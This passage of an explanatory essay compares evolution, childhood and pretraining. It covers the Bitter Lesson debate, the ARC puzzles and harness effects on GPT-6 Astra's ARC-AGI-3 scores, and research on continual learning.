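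At two bytes each, a billion parameters would take up 2 gigabytes, a little under three times the genome's capacity. This similarity in size is not evidence that the genome and Karpathy's core hold the same thing, because the core would include ways of thinking that people learn. Developers may also be unable to separate thinking from facts so neatly. Language models seem to do arithmetic partly with many narrow rules, and it is hard to say whether such a rule is a fact or a way of thinking.

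In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that pretraining is an attempt to fill the role of both evolution and childhood, but differs greatly from each. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply.

Sutskever thinks evolution gave people a lot of built-in help with vision, hearing and movement. He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home. But evolution can't have prepared anyone for programming, and people still learn it from far fewer examples than models need. He concludes that people probably have a better general way of learning than models do.

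This is a reasonable argument against an inherited module for programming, but it doesn't rule out help from older abilities. Programmers may use inherited capacities for space, number or language, just as readers use visual mechanisms that evolved long before writing. The argument is also weaker for language itself, which is much older than programming.

The content of pretraining most closely resembles culture, since people wrote most of the text. Patel cites Quintin Pope's argument that people had roughly modern brains 60,000 years ago but began farming only about 10,000 years ago, and spent the intervening time developing ways to pass on knowledge. A model receives the results of that work in one training run. Karpathy replied that language models still had no culture of their own, in which one model might write a book for other models to learn from.

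### The Bitter Lesson and the case for innate structure

Researchers were arguing about built-in knowledge long before these interviews. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that methods that could use ever more computation had beaten methods based on researchers' knowledge of a problem. Chess programs built to encode what grandmasters know lost to programs that searched far more positions. He saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and vision, and concluded that researchers should build in only general methods of search and learning, and use those methods to discover the rest.

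Gary Marcus had made the opposite case in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He pointed out that AlphaZero's programmers had given it the rules of each game and a method of searching through possible moves, so it did not start from nothing. He argued that AI would need more innate machinery, including ways to represent objects, places, causes and variables.

Sutton's advice about methods has fared better so far. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned to predict how a game would unfold without being given the rules, although its programmers still supplied the search method. Transformers have learned to write grammatical text without a built-in grammar, and small networks have learned to use placeholders without features designed for symbols.

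Marcus's complaint that neural networks generalise poorly has held up better than his remedy. Sutton told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers kept adjusting it. Sutskever told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Neither wants to solve this by building in knowledge about objects or causes.

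Language models fit the Bitter Lesson only in part. Sutton grants that they use massive computation, but says they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, and told Patel that his lesson describes one period of history and might not hold for the next 70 years. The lesson is also about engineering, and engineers can buy faster computers each year, which natural selection could not do. The lesson could therefore be entirely correct even if the human brain were full of evolved modules.

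### Puzzles that need only core knowledge

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. He wanted them to require only knowledge that he thought all people share, such as objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. This list draws on Spelke's work on core knowledge in infants. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with red.

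People do well at these puzzles without practice. Two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. At launch, every leading model scored below 1% (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*).

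Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher verified scores. These scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's memory features, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

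| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard scores are fairer for comparing companies. The difference between the columns suggests that much of what Astra lacked was memory of what it had already tried. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6.

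A harness can also contain knowledge of a particular game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. General memory features carried over to new games far better than hand-written strategies.

Astra also learned quickly within the games. ARC Prize reports that it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and that it reduced unfamiliar games to compact logical rules, using its own shorthand. But the action count covers only play, so it leaves out Astra's pretraining and the people's childhoods.

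Specific preparation could have helped too. Sutskever told Patel that developers take inspiration from public tests, probably unintentionally, when they choose what to train models on. We can't tell from the scores how much of Astra's ability came from practice on similar games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, according to the test's organisers, closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

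### What a machine's success implies about brains

Astra has no wiring shaped by natural selection, so its success shows that these games don't require such wiring, but people may still use it to solve them. A skill that one species has to learn can be innate in another. Most people have to learn to swim, for example, but frog and salamander embryos don't. In the 1920s, the psychologist Leonard Carmichael kept some under anaesthetic until untreated embryos of the same age were swimming. When the drug wore off, the anaesthetised embryos swam too, without any practice.

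Training on human text complicates even the conclusion about machines. Suppose someone writes that she moved the sofa to reach a ball that had rolled behind it. The sentence makes sense only if the ball still exists when nobody can see it, and a model that learns to predict many such sentences can learn that objects continue to exist when unseen. If infants inherit this idea, part of what evolution gave the writers has reached the model through their writing. Stories and arguments likewise contain much about what people fear, want and admire.

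Astra's results are therefore evidence that a learner can do without innate core knowledge when it has the writings of people who may have had it. To test whether a learner could do without both, researchers would have to train it without human writing. The networks that learned from a virtual chick's view passed such a test, but only for recognising objects.

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu tried something similar with ARC puzzles in 2025. Their network, CompressARC, has about 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains from scratch on each puzzle alone, and it solved about 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But Liao and Gu designed it to treat rotated grids and swapped colours alike unless something in the puzzle distinguishes them. The architecture therefore supplies some of what other networks learn from data.

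### What models still lack

Unlike a person, a language model usually stops learning when its training ends. Patel points out that most of a model's computation goes into running it after training, when it learns nothing lasting. Karpathy compares a model's current conversation to what a person remembers from the day. He thinks sleep moves some of those memories into the brain's long-term connections, and models have no equivalent.

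Patel illustrated the difference with Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter version has about 0.07 bits of storage for each token in its training data, but it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in a conversation, or 35 million times as much. These figures measure space rather than useful knowledge, but they help explain why a model can answer detailed questions about a chapter included in the conversation but can give only the gist of one from its training data. Better memory, like that of the Provider Adapter harness, helps within a task without changing the parameters.

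Sutskever thinks models may also lack something like emotions. He described a man who lost his feelings after brain damage but remained articulate and could still solve puzzles. The man took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions help people judge how well things are going before they know the final result, as a chess player knows that losing a piece is bad before the game ends. One patient is weak evidence, since the injury could have damaged other abilities, but the idea fits Marblestone's account of the brain's built-in rewards.

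Some companies are betting that a better way of learning would close much of the gap with people. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, but little else is known about it, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He told Patel that he has ideas about why people learn so well but couldn't discuss them. He argued that researchers can test a new idea without the largest computers, because the first experiments with transformers used no more than 64 graphics processors. His reasoning is sound, but the company hadn't published any results yet, so outsiders had nothing to assess. He also conceded that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the problem harder.

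Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their goal as a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. They argue that the world is too complex for any system to learn in advance, so it has to keep updating what it knows. The article is an investor's account of the founders' aims and includes no test results.

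Their approach does build on published work. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, as the networks gradually lost the ability to learn. A method called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units, prevented this decline. Sutton also says that related ideas can stop networks from forgetting old tasks when they learn new ones, but this experiment didn't solve that separate problem.

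### What training must supply

The positions in this dispute imply different lists of what a developer must provide. The last column of the table describes the intermediate position of Byrnes and Marblestone, who think much of what evolution supplied is in the brain's rewards. The lists aren't fixed, because a developer can often make up for a shortage in one row with more in another. For example, CompressARC relies on architecture instead of data, while language models rely on an enormous amount of human text.

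| What training must supply | Evolved modularity view | Universal learner view | Knowledge in rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Experience suited to each module, or enough human text to make up for missing modules | Varied experience, in about the amount a child gets if the learning rule is as good as a brain's | Experience that the learner's own drives lead it to seek out |
| Architecture | Separate learning systems for such things as objects, people and language | One general learner, perhaps with different settings in different regions | A general learner, simple innate detectors and reactions, and predictors that connect them |
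| Objectives | Goals suited to each recurring problem that ancestors faced | A few general ones, such as predicting what comes next and gaining reward | Many specific rewards, some of which change as the learner develops |
| Environments | Situations that resemble those problems, unless engineers build the modules directly | A rich world where the learner can act and see the results | A world with other people or agents, so that social rewards have something to respond to |
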